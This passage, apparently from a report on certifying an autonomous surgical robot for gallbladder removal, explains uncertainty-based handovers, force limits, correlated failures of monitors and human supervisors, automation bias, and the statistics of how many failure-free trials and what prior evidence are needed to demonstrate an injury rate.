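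*Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports that AI led to changes in 27% of anatomical annotations and that assessors considered 70% of those changes safer. That leaves about 8% of all annotations with changes they did not consider safer. A program trained on surgeons' labels can also learn their mistakes, since surgeons often disagree about whether a video shows the critical view.

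### Refusing and handing over

A robot can also stop when it is uncertain. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) estimates uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. If the networks disagree strongly, the situation probably differs from their training, and the system returns control to the surgeon. The alternative is to let the supervisor decide when to take over. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that this is a heavy burden, because the supervisor has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next.

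False alarms limit how cautious a robot can usefully be. Suppose an uncertainty detector stops the operation in 9 out of 10 cases where the robot would misidentify the duct, and in 5% of the others. In 1,000 operations, it would give about 6 real alarms and 50 false ones. A hospital doing 200 operations a year would see about 10 false alarms and 1 real one, and its surgeons might start to ignore the alarms.

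Each handover also carries a risk, because the surgeon has to work out what the robot has done and whether it was right. If 5 in 1,000 handovers led to a serious injury, the 56 handovers would cause 0.28 injuries per 1,000 operations, more than a quarter of the budget. The detector would still be worth having, because it would prevent 0.63 injuries. If it gave false alarms in 15% of operations instead of 5%, handovers would cause 0.78 injuries, more than the detector would prevent.

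The best time for the AI to refuse to continue is before the first clip, when the surgeon can take over an untouched duct. After that, it is better to refuse during a return movement, when the instrument is away from the tissue, than in the middle of a cut. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* studied emergency handovers on a da Vinci console, but its 15 participants took control of a simulated car.

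### Limiting force and movement

Simple software can limit a robot's force, speed and position regardless of what its neural networks command. Such a program can be short enough for engineers to check much more thoroughly than they could check a neural network.

*ARTS* (2026) reports that, on a research platform for surgical robots, an arm moving at 10 mm per second travelled another 0.72 mm after the safeguard triggered a stop, and one moving at 100 mm per second travelled another 7.76 mm. Designers therefore have to set the boundary several millimetres from the duct or make the robot slow down near it. A surgeon who took half a second to react would let the arm travel 5 mm at the lower speed and 50 mm at the higher one, so software is much better suited to stopping a wrong movement. In a very small test, the platform's collision monitor gave no false alarms while three experts and three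 novices performed a training exercise.

These limits do little to prevent misidentification, because software can keep a blade away from the main duct only if it knows where the duct is. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods such as control barrier functions, which override commands that would take a machine across a boundary, rely on explicit assumptions about the environment. In surgery, one such assumption is that the duct has not moved since the software located it.

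### When safeguards fail together

An independent monitor is a separate program that watches the robot and can stop it. Its value, like that of a human supervisor, depends on whether it fails in the same operations as the robot.

Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous error in 1 operation in 100, and its supervisor misses 1 error in 10. If these failures are independent, 1 operation in 1,000 ends in an injury, which is exactly the limit. Now suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have inflamed tissue that is hard for both the AI and the supervisor to interpret. In the table, the AI and the supervisor are each 11 times as likely to fail with these patients as with the others, but their average rates are unchanged. The supervisor's average is the miss rate that testers would find if they planted one error in every operation.

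| | 900 straightforward patients | 100 difficult patients | All 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Supervisor's miss rate | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Errors that nobody stops | 0.225 | 3.025 | 3.25 |

The injury rate is now more than three times the limit, though neither the AI nor the supervisor has got worse on average. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In the worst case, the supervisor would miss every error the AI made, and the rate would be 1 in 100. If the robot refused all the difficult patients, its rate among the rest would be 1 in 4,000, but surgeons would have to treat the difficult patients, and the robot would need a reliable way to recognise them.

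The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program, then running the versions together and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

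The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters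 of the technique criticised the experiment, and the researchers published a reply.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI coding agents and the original specification. Among the 48 programs that passed the acceptance test, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Using different programming languages helped very little. Shape of Code counted 424 to 426 shared failures within each of the three languages, so nearly all of these inputs made at least two programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity had caused none of the shared faults they examined.

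Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes, and 68% of the combinations never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below 1, so a certifier who assumed independence would have expected an improvement of several hundredfold instead of the actual threefold.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one AI model had written all three. These studies tested code, and networks that interpret video may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a robot's monitor should use a different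 model from the robot's own, trained on different data, and ideally a different sensor, such as a camera that detects a fluorescent dye in the bile ducts.

Testing may fail to reveal a shared weakness if the required rate is very low. Butler and Finelli consider two programs that would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. At the rates in the gallbladder example, joint failures are common enough to measure. Testers can plant errors in a simulator and count how many get past both the monitor and the surgeon, instead of measuring each one's miss rate separately and multiplying the two.

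### How well people catch an AI's errors

Several experiments have planted errors in this way, mostly with doctors interpreting images or written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

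Even the most experienced group therefore gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong. If surgeons caught the robot's misidentifications no better than these radiologists caught bad advice, the fault tree's 0.7 injuries per 1,000 would rise to about 3.8. The comparison is rough, since cutting the wrong duct is a different kind of mistake from misrating a mammogram. The radiologists also saw wrong advice in almost a third of the later cases, while a surgeon supervising a good robot might see one dangerous error a year, and people may be less alert to errors that rare.

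Other studies found smaller effects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right management for 84.0% of breast cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 67.3% when it had been made wrong on purpose. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

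Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. That figure can't be used as a supervisor's miss rate, because it leaves out errors the experts would have made anyway.

Training does not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases. They could ignore the chatbot's advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received sound advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1%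 for those who received wrong advice in three of the six cases.

A surgeon watching a robot also has much less time than a doctor reading an image. SRT-H's lower-level network plans about two seconds of movement at once, so a surgeon may have to notice and stop a wrong cut within that time. In Rosbach's study, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experience may not make people step in sooner. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that experienced users gave a failing robot more time to recover than novices did, which is reasonable when the robot is stuck near a wall but dangerous when it is about to cut.

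Designers can give the surgeon more time by making the robot wait for approval before each cut. At 200 operations a year, the surgeon would approve about 400 cuts, nearly all of them correct, and might start approving them automatically. Having the surgeon mark the duct on the screen before seeing the robot's choice would probably help. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

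Supervisors can also make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. A fault tree should therefore include both the injuries that supervisors prevent and those they cause by intervening unnecessarily.

In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues point out that designers of surgical AI assume the surgeon will provide critical oversight. They warn that surgeons may instead notice only the AI outputs that confirm their existing beliefs, and they compare this to the visual illusions behind many duct injuries.

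The gallbladder robot is especially vulnerable to this because the surgeon exposes the tubes before the robot starts. If the surgeon has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct, the robot may cut the main duct while everything looks as the surgeon expected. The supervisor's chance of missing that error is close to 100%, and the fault tree above leaves it out. Surgeons cause major duct injuries in about 1 in 1,000 planned operations, mostly through misidentification, so this cause alone could use up nearly the whole budget. An independent check before the first clip would have to catch about 9 in 10 of the surgeon's mistakes to keep this cause within the reserve of 0.1 per 1,000.

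## How many trials a direct test needs

The figures in a fault tree are only targets until somebody measures them. The most direct way to test whether the gallbladder robot meets its overall limit is to run it many times and count the failures. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, and considerably more if some do.

### A test that allows no failures

Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* in each trial, and no trial affects another. Its chance of completing one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and its chance of completing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, a 37% chance of completing 1,000 and just under a 5% chance of completing 2,995. A test that requires 2,995 successes in a row can therefore demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence,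 meaning that a robot that fails at least 1 time in 1,000 would pass less than 5% of the time.

For other limits, testers need the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper confidence bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

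Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported keyhole operations with no complications. One of their examples was a cut bile duct. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting one can claim, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. They advised using the rule only for more than 30 cases, because it overstates the bound with fewer.

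| Limit | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 99% confidence | Time for one hospital doing 200 operations a year, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 150 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 1,500 years |

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, contains rounded versions of the same figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces them. Reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

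### What eight successes show

The 31% upper bound for SRT-H, which completed all eight procedures, is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)⁸ equals 0.05. The rule of three would give 37.5%.

Counting steps instead of procedures does not get more out of the experiment. Eight procedures of 17 steps make 136 step executions, and 136 successes give an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per step. But a procedure succeeds only if all 17 steps do, so a robot that fails 2.2% of the time at each step will fail in 31% of procedures. Counting the eight procedures directly gives the same bound, because (1 − *p*)¹³⁶ is (1 − *p*)¹⁷ raised to the eighth power. Counting steps makes the figure look better only if the rate per step is quoted without converting it back to a rate per procedure.

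Treating each step separately is worse. Each of the 17 steps succeeded in all eight trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 31%, and a procedure whose steps all failed at that rate would fail 99.8% of the time. That figure is far too pessimistic because it assumes every step is as bad as its test allows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%.

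Dividing the system at an AND gate, where two things must both go wrong, reduces the number of trials. The fault tree in the previous section allows 7 misidentifications per 1,000 operations. If the surgeon misses 1 in 10 of them, there are 0.7 injuries per 1,000 operations. Demonstrating that injury rate directly takes 4,279 trials without an injury. Demonstrating the two parts separately takes 427 trials without a misidentification and 29 planted errors, all of which the surgeon must catch. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the surgeon and the robot fail independently, which they may not.

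### How a good robot can fail the test

The test limits to 5% the chance of approving a robot that injures patients too often, but it doesn't limit the chance of rejecting one that is safe enough. A robot that injures 1 patient in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an injury. A robot that injures 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot would need an injury rate of about 1 in 58,000.

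Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* calls a plot of the chance of passing against the true failure rate an operating characteristic curve. Manufacturers often use these curves to decide how to inspect batches of goods. In medicine the producer's risk falls on patients too, because a rejected robot may have been safer than the surgeons.

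Testers can reduce this risk by allowing some failures and running more trials. The upper bound, called an exact binomial bound, is then the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Passing any of the four tests in the table gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a robot at half the limit passes | Chance that a robot at a tenth of the limit passes |
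|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Allowing one or two failures is worthwhile when a robot is far better than the limit. A robot that is only twice as good as the limit needs a very large test, because the two rates are close and hard to tell apart. If the trials were on patients, a robot at half the limit would cause about ten serious duct injuries during that test. Surgeons who injured 1 patient in 1,000 would injure about 19 of the same patients, so the test would not necessarily be unethical, but an ethics committee would want good evidence before allowing it.

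### Deciding when to stop

Extending a test after a failure makes it easier to pass. Suppose testers plan 2,995 trials, extend to 4,742 if there is one failure, and extend again to 6,294 if there are two. A robot exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests on its own, but with three chances to pass, its overall chance rises to about 9%.

A sequential test avoids this problem by setting rules in advance that can end the test after any trial. According to *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, Abraham Wald and George Barnard worked out the acceptance and rejection limits in the 1940s. Testers choose a failure rate they would gladly accept, such as 1 in 10,000, and a higher one they want to reject, such as 1 in 1,000. After each trial, they divide the probability of the results so far at the higher rate by their probability at the lower rate. Each success lowers this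 ratio by about 0.09%, and each failure multiplies it by ten. If the testers tolerate a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the robot and the same risk of wrongly rejecting it, they reject it when the ratio reaches 19 and accept it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

With these settings, a robot that never fails passes after 3,270 trials. One failure raises that to about 5,830. A robot that fails twice within roughly the first 1,850 trials is rejected. A robot that fails 1 time in 10,000 would need just under 4,200 trials on average, compared with 6,294 for a fixed test with similar risks. For a dangerous robot that fails 1 time in 200, the test would usually end after about 400 trials, so far fewer patients would be exposed to it.

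The method works best when results arrive quickly, but most duct injuries are discovered only after the operation. Thirty hospitals each doing 200 operations a year could finish all 2,995 operations in six months, before doctors had found many of the injuries. Testers using pig organs can cut the organ open immediately afterwards to see which tube the robot cut, but they are then measuring a failure, such as a cut in the wrong place, rather than the harm that the limit describes.

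Robotics researchers have started to use sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents one for deciding which of two robot control programs is better. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed batches, partly because it can give partial credit for an unfinished task. Partial credit helps when comparing average performance, but it would help much less with duct injuries, because a robot can make excellent progress in every operation and still cut the wrong duct once in 500. Sequential tests also still need many trials when the error limit is low. In the example above, even a perfect robot needs about 3,270, slightly more than in the simplest fixed test.

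### Trials that are not independent

The arithmetic assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the patients the robot will treat. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that this is reasonable for a system that is seldom used and resets itself between uses. It is doubtful for a driverless car, since a sudden change in conditions may cause a string of mistakes. If trials tend to succeed or fail together, a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it would be if the trials were independent. Salako and Zhao find cases in which an assessor should have less confidence after a perfect record than after one with a few failures, partly because a perfect record may be a sign that the trials were correlated.

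Surgical trials can easily become correlated because organs are expensive to prepare. SRT-H's roughly 18,000 training demonstrations came from only 34 pig gallbladders, because Hansen and colleagues repeated each step many times on the same organ. To preserve the organ, they used clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close, and made the real clip or cut only on the last repetition. This is a sensible way to collect training data. If testers did the same and saw no failures in 18,000 repetitions, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 6,000. But if the result depended entirely on the organ, they would have only 34 independent trials, and the bound would be 8.4%, or 1 in 12. Most of the repetitions would also have left out the irreversible step.

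A shared operator or setup causes the same problem. In the training data, one person recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, all on one robot. On one organ, the team mounted a small camera upside down. Thousands of trials with a correctly mounted camera would not show how the robot would behave if a hospital made that mistake after approval. Testers should therefore spread the trials over many organs, robots, hospitals and supervising surgeons, and report how many of each they used.

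The problem is worse when researchers count readings instead of operations. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a learned program to remove the appendix from live rabbits with an electrically heated instrument. They checked 108 readings taken while the program was applying heat, and the instrument's jaws were closed in all of them, as they should be. But the readings were taken a tenth of a second apart in three rabbits, so as evidence about the next rabbit, they are much closer to three trials than to 108.

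### Deciding what counts as a failure

The same experiment shows why testers have to define failure beforehand. The robot completed the operation in three of four rabbits, with a surgeon telling it when to move on to each phase. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over control with one of the robot's arms in an awkward position, and a safety program stopped the robot before the learned program could act. The surgeon finished by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation. Yee and colleagues attribute the fourth result to the controller, not the learned program.

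That explanation may well be right, but there are still three ways to count the results. If failure means harm to the animal, there were no failures in four trials and the upper bound is 53%. If we count only the operations in which the learned program acted, there were no failures in three and the bound is 63%. If failure means an operation that the robot did not finish, there was one in four and the bound is 75%. A patient would care about the whole machine, so a certifier should not let a manufacturer remove a trial because the fault lay in a component other than the learned program.

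A similar question arises with SRT-H. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that the robot completed every step without error and corrected itself about six times per procedure. Both statements can be true if an error means a step that was never completed. If every movement that needed correcting counted as a failure, the eight procedures would include nearly 50 failures.

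Written criteria help in judging whether a trial succeeded. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical robot programs in simulated video, lists the criteria for a successful first clip. The clip applier must surround the left tube and close, the clip must stay on when the applier opens, and both arms must then make specified movements. A trial that misses any criterion is a failure. For an injury test, the criteria would also need to specify who checks that the left tube is the cystic duct, preferably somebody who did not prepare the organ.

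Testers also have to decide how to count refusals, because a robot that refused every patient would never injure anyone. In simulator tests, Yee and colleagues found that one of the programs least likely to strain the instrument's entry point also never closed the instrument's jaws on tissue, so they chose between programs by how often each completed the whole approach without straining the entry point. Testers of the gallbladder robot similarly need to report both the number of injuries per operation it starts, including any after a handover, and the share of patients it refuses.

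### Cases that are too easy

A robot that exceeds its error limit can still pass a test that leaves out difficult cases. Suppose a robot never fails on normal anatomy but injures 1 in 50 patients with abnormal anatomy. If those patients make up 10% of the total, about the share of organs that Hansen and colleagues excluded, the robot injures 2 in 1,000 patients overall. That is twice the limit, yet the robot would pass any number of trials on normal organs.

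Including difficult patients in their natural proportion makes the average injury rate representative, but 2,995 trials would then contain only about 300 of them. Even with no failures, testers could show only that the injury rate in that group was below 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need another 2,995 trials on difficult patients alone. A certifier must either demonstrate the limit for each group at great cost, approve the robot only for the groups tested, or accept an average that may hide a high injury rate in a small group.

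### Repairs and updates

If the robot fails and engineers fix the cause, the testers have to start counting again. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has all ten defects fixed. Neither has any known defects at the end, but the second will probably fail in new ways. They also think a new version or different hardware requires a new test unless somebody can justify keeping the old results. A manufacturer that updated its robot every three months would need about 12,000 trials a year.

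One alternative is to plot the software's failure rate after each repair, fit a curve and use it to predict the latest version's rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to about 1 in 1,300 after the sixth. The fitted line implied that each repair divided the failure rate by about four, and it put the next rate at about 1 in 16,000. But the last three measured improvements had averaged only a factor of about 1.5. A certifier who relied on the line would have assumed, without observing it, that the next repair reduced the failure rate twelvefold.

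Daniels and Tudor also object to treating software failures as random. A program with a 16-bit counter could work correctly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years without showing it. A perfect record would not have warned of either failure. Supporters of statistical testing reply that although a program always fails under the same conditions, nobody can predict when those conditions will arise.

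For the gallbladder robot, the supporters have the stronger argument about failures that depend on anatomy, because patients arrive in an unpredictable order. A misleading shadow that appears in 1 patient in 800 behaves much like a random failure. The objection still applies to faults that depend on the date, the time since the last restart or the number of operations performed. More trials on ordinary patients may never reveal these faults, so engineers have to look for them by inspecting the program and testing it at its limits.

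### When testing would take a million years

The best-known calculation of test times concerns systems with far lower permitted failure rates than surgery. Butler and Finelli considered a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

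Even those figures are optimistic. If a test ended at the first failure and wrongly rejected a good system only 5% of the time, it would have a better than even chance of accepting a system ten times worse than required. Waiting for three failures would reduce that chance to about 2% but take 342 years with 10,000 units. Predicting reliability from a series of repairs does not help either. For the six programs that Butler and Finelli examined, just finding the last fault that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

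They describe one exception, where a test is feasible because inputs arrive rarely in use and testers can run them much faster. A flight control system might process ten inputs a second, so it must almost never mishandle one to meet its hourly limit. A system that receives one input a day can fail far more often per input and still meet the same limit. The table gives their results for the one-in-a-billion limit when each test takes a tenth of a second.

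| Inputs received in normal use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems would benefit. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also have to check each answer, which may take longer than running the program.

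Surgery meets the first condition but not the second. If each operation counts as one input, a robot doing 200 operations a year receives less than one a day. But nobody can do an operation in a tenth of a second. Tissue can only stretch so fast, and Krieger's team ran SRT-H slowly so that people could intervene. Suppose testers need an hour to dissect a pig gallbladder, run the robot and inspect the result, which may well be too little. One rig running 2,000 hours a year would then take about 18 months to complete 2,995 trials, and ten rigs would take about two months. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, ten rigs would need 15 years and about 300,000 gallbladders. The gallbladder robot's limit is testable because it is comparatively high. To demonstrate a much lower limit, testers would need some credit for earlier evidence.

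The robot's network for identifying the duct comes close to the exception because it can process recorded video much faster than surgeons can operate. Testers could run it on 2,995 recorded operations in a short time, but surgeons would still need to mark the correct duct in each recording, and frames from the same operation would not count as separate trials. The recordings also can't show how the tissue would have moved if the robot had been holding the instruments.

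## Combining trials with earlier evidence

Before the gallbladder robot's first trial, its engineers have already tested its parts, run it in simulators and perhaps built similar machines. The direct test excludes this evidence, so a team with ten years of relevant experience needs the same 2,995 failure-free trials as a team with none. Including the earlier evidence can cut that number to several hundred, but only if the evidence is strong.

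### What past success predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far anyone can trust a program that has never failed. If it has run for a time *t*₀ without a failure, and nobody had any idea of its failure rate beforehand, its chance of running for a further time *t* without a failure is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). A robot that had done 1,000 operations without an injury would have about an even chance of doing another 1,000 without one, a 91% chance of doing another 100, and a 9% chance of doing another 10,000. The chances are this low because many failure rates are compatible with a perfect record.

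This rules out relying on tests alone for systems with the strictest reliability requirements. An observer with no prior knowledge has to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance that the next billion will also be failure-free. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good development methods, mathematical proofs and backup versions of the software. Each adds some confidence, but they found that even the combination falls far short. They concluded that nobody could validate what they called ultra-high dependability, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, in a system that relies on complex software. Developers might achieve it, but they would not know until the system had been in use for a very long time.

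They were more hopeful about surgery. They thought a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, since people make mistakes in surgery fairly often. A limit of 1 in 1,000 falls in this more modest range.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited a paper they had written about 20 years earlier and judged that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but people then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. A common misreading had credited them with a fixed limit, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident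 people can be in a claimed failure rate.

### Updating a belief

Bayesian inference combines earlier beliefs with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Each result then shifts probability towards the rates that made that result more likely.

Suppose there are 1,000 robot designs, of which 900 injure 1 patient in 10,000 and 100 injure slightly more than 1 in 1,000. An assessor who picks a design at random can be 90% sure that it is one of the safer 900. If each design is used in 830 operations, about 828 of the safer designs and 44 of the others will injure nobody. An assessor whose design injured nobody can then be 95% sure that it is one of the safer ones, because they make up 828 of the 872 designs without injuries.

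Real assessors have more than two rates to consider. A complete prior gives a probability to every range of rates between 0 and 100%, and hardly anyone knows enough to write one down, so many people pick a mathematically convenient prior. Two popular choices are the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%. With the uniform prior, the gallbladder robot needs 2,994 failure-free procedures for 95% confidence that it meets its limit. With the Jeffreys prior, it needs only about 1,920. The difference of more than 1,000 procedures comes entirely from the choice of prior. That choice would have little effect after hundreds of failures, but it can decide the result when there are few or none.

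### Assuming the least favourable case

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the tests, so that no unstated assumption can make the robot look safer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the least favourable prior for this kind of belief. If there are no failures, it places the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the belief allows. It places the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because a robot barely over the limit is the hardest kind of bad robot to detect. If assessors have prior confidence *θ* in a rate of at most *ε*, and *n* procedures follow without a failure, their confidence that the rate is within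 the limit *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free procedures needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 830 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 10% | about 5,710 |
| Direct test, no prior | 2,995 |

Assessors who are 50% sure that a robot is good need more trials than a direct test that uses no prior. This is because the direct test limits how often a bad robot would pass, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this particular robot is good. The Bayesian method also places all of the assessors' remaining 50% probability just above the limit. With these figures, a prior saves trials only if assessors are at least 56% sure.

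The method can't support a claim stronger than the prior belief. This prior gives no confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000, however many procedures the robot completes.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much confidence a convenient prior can add unnoticed. Under a uniform prior, a program needs 4,602 successes in a row to justify a 99% chance of handling the next 46 tasks correctly. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on where they put the boundaries, so most of the original confidence had come from the prior's assumed shape within those ranges.

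A single failure can cancel the advantage of a strong prior. The direct test that allows one failure takes 4,742 trials. With 90% prior confidence, the conservative method takes about 5,400 if assessors are certain that the robot's true failure rate is no lower than 1 in 100,000, and about 7,700 if it could be as low as 1 in a million. If they cannot rule out a rate of zero, no number of successes will restore their confidence. In the least favourable case, good robots almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence that this robot is bad. Salako and Muhammad reach a similar result and defend it, arguing that the assessors' limited beliefs do not rule out that explanation.

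### What could justify 90%

The 830 procedures raise confidence in the limit only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence comes from the prior. The prior also concerns a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times lower than the limit. It would take about 23,000 successes to give 90% confidence in that rate from trials alone, so the assessors must get that confidence from other evidence.

Earlier evidence could come from the manufacturer's record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if all *n* of a developer's earlier products met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the manufacturer would need eight earlier robots that all achieved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate directly for one robot takes almost 30,000 failure-free operations. No company has such a record in autonomous soft-tissue surgery.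 The formula also applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are.

A simple safety mechanism that engineers can check thoroughly is a more promising basis for prior confidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using one when the main system relies on machine learning. In the gallbladder robot, software that limits force and speed would qualify, but it would do little about misidentified anatomy, which takes up most of the robot's error budget. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on driverless cars, called the search for strong enough prior beliefs an unsolved problem.

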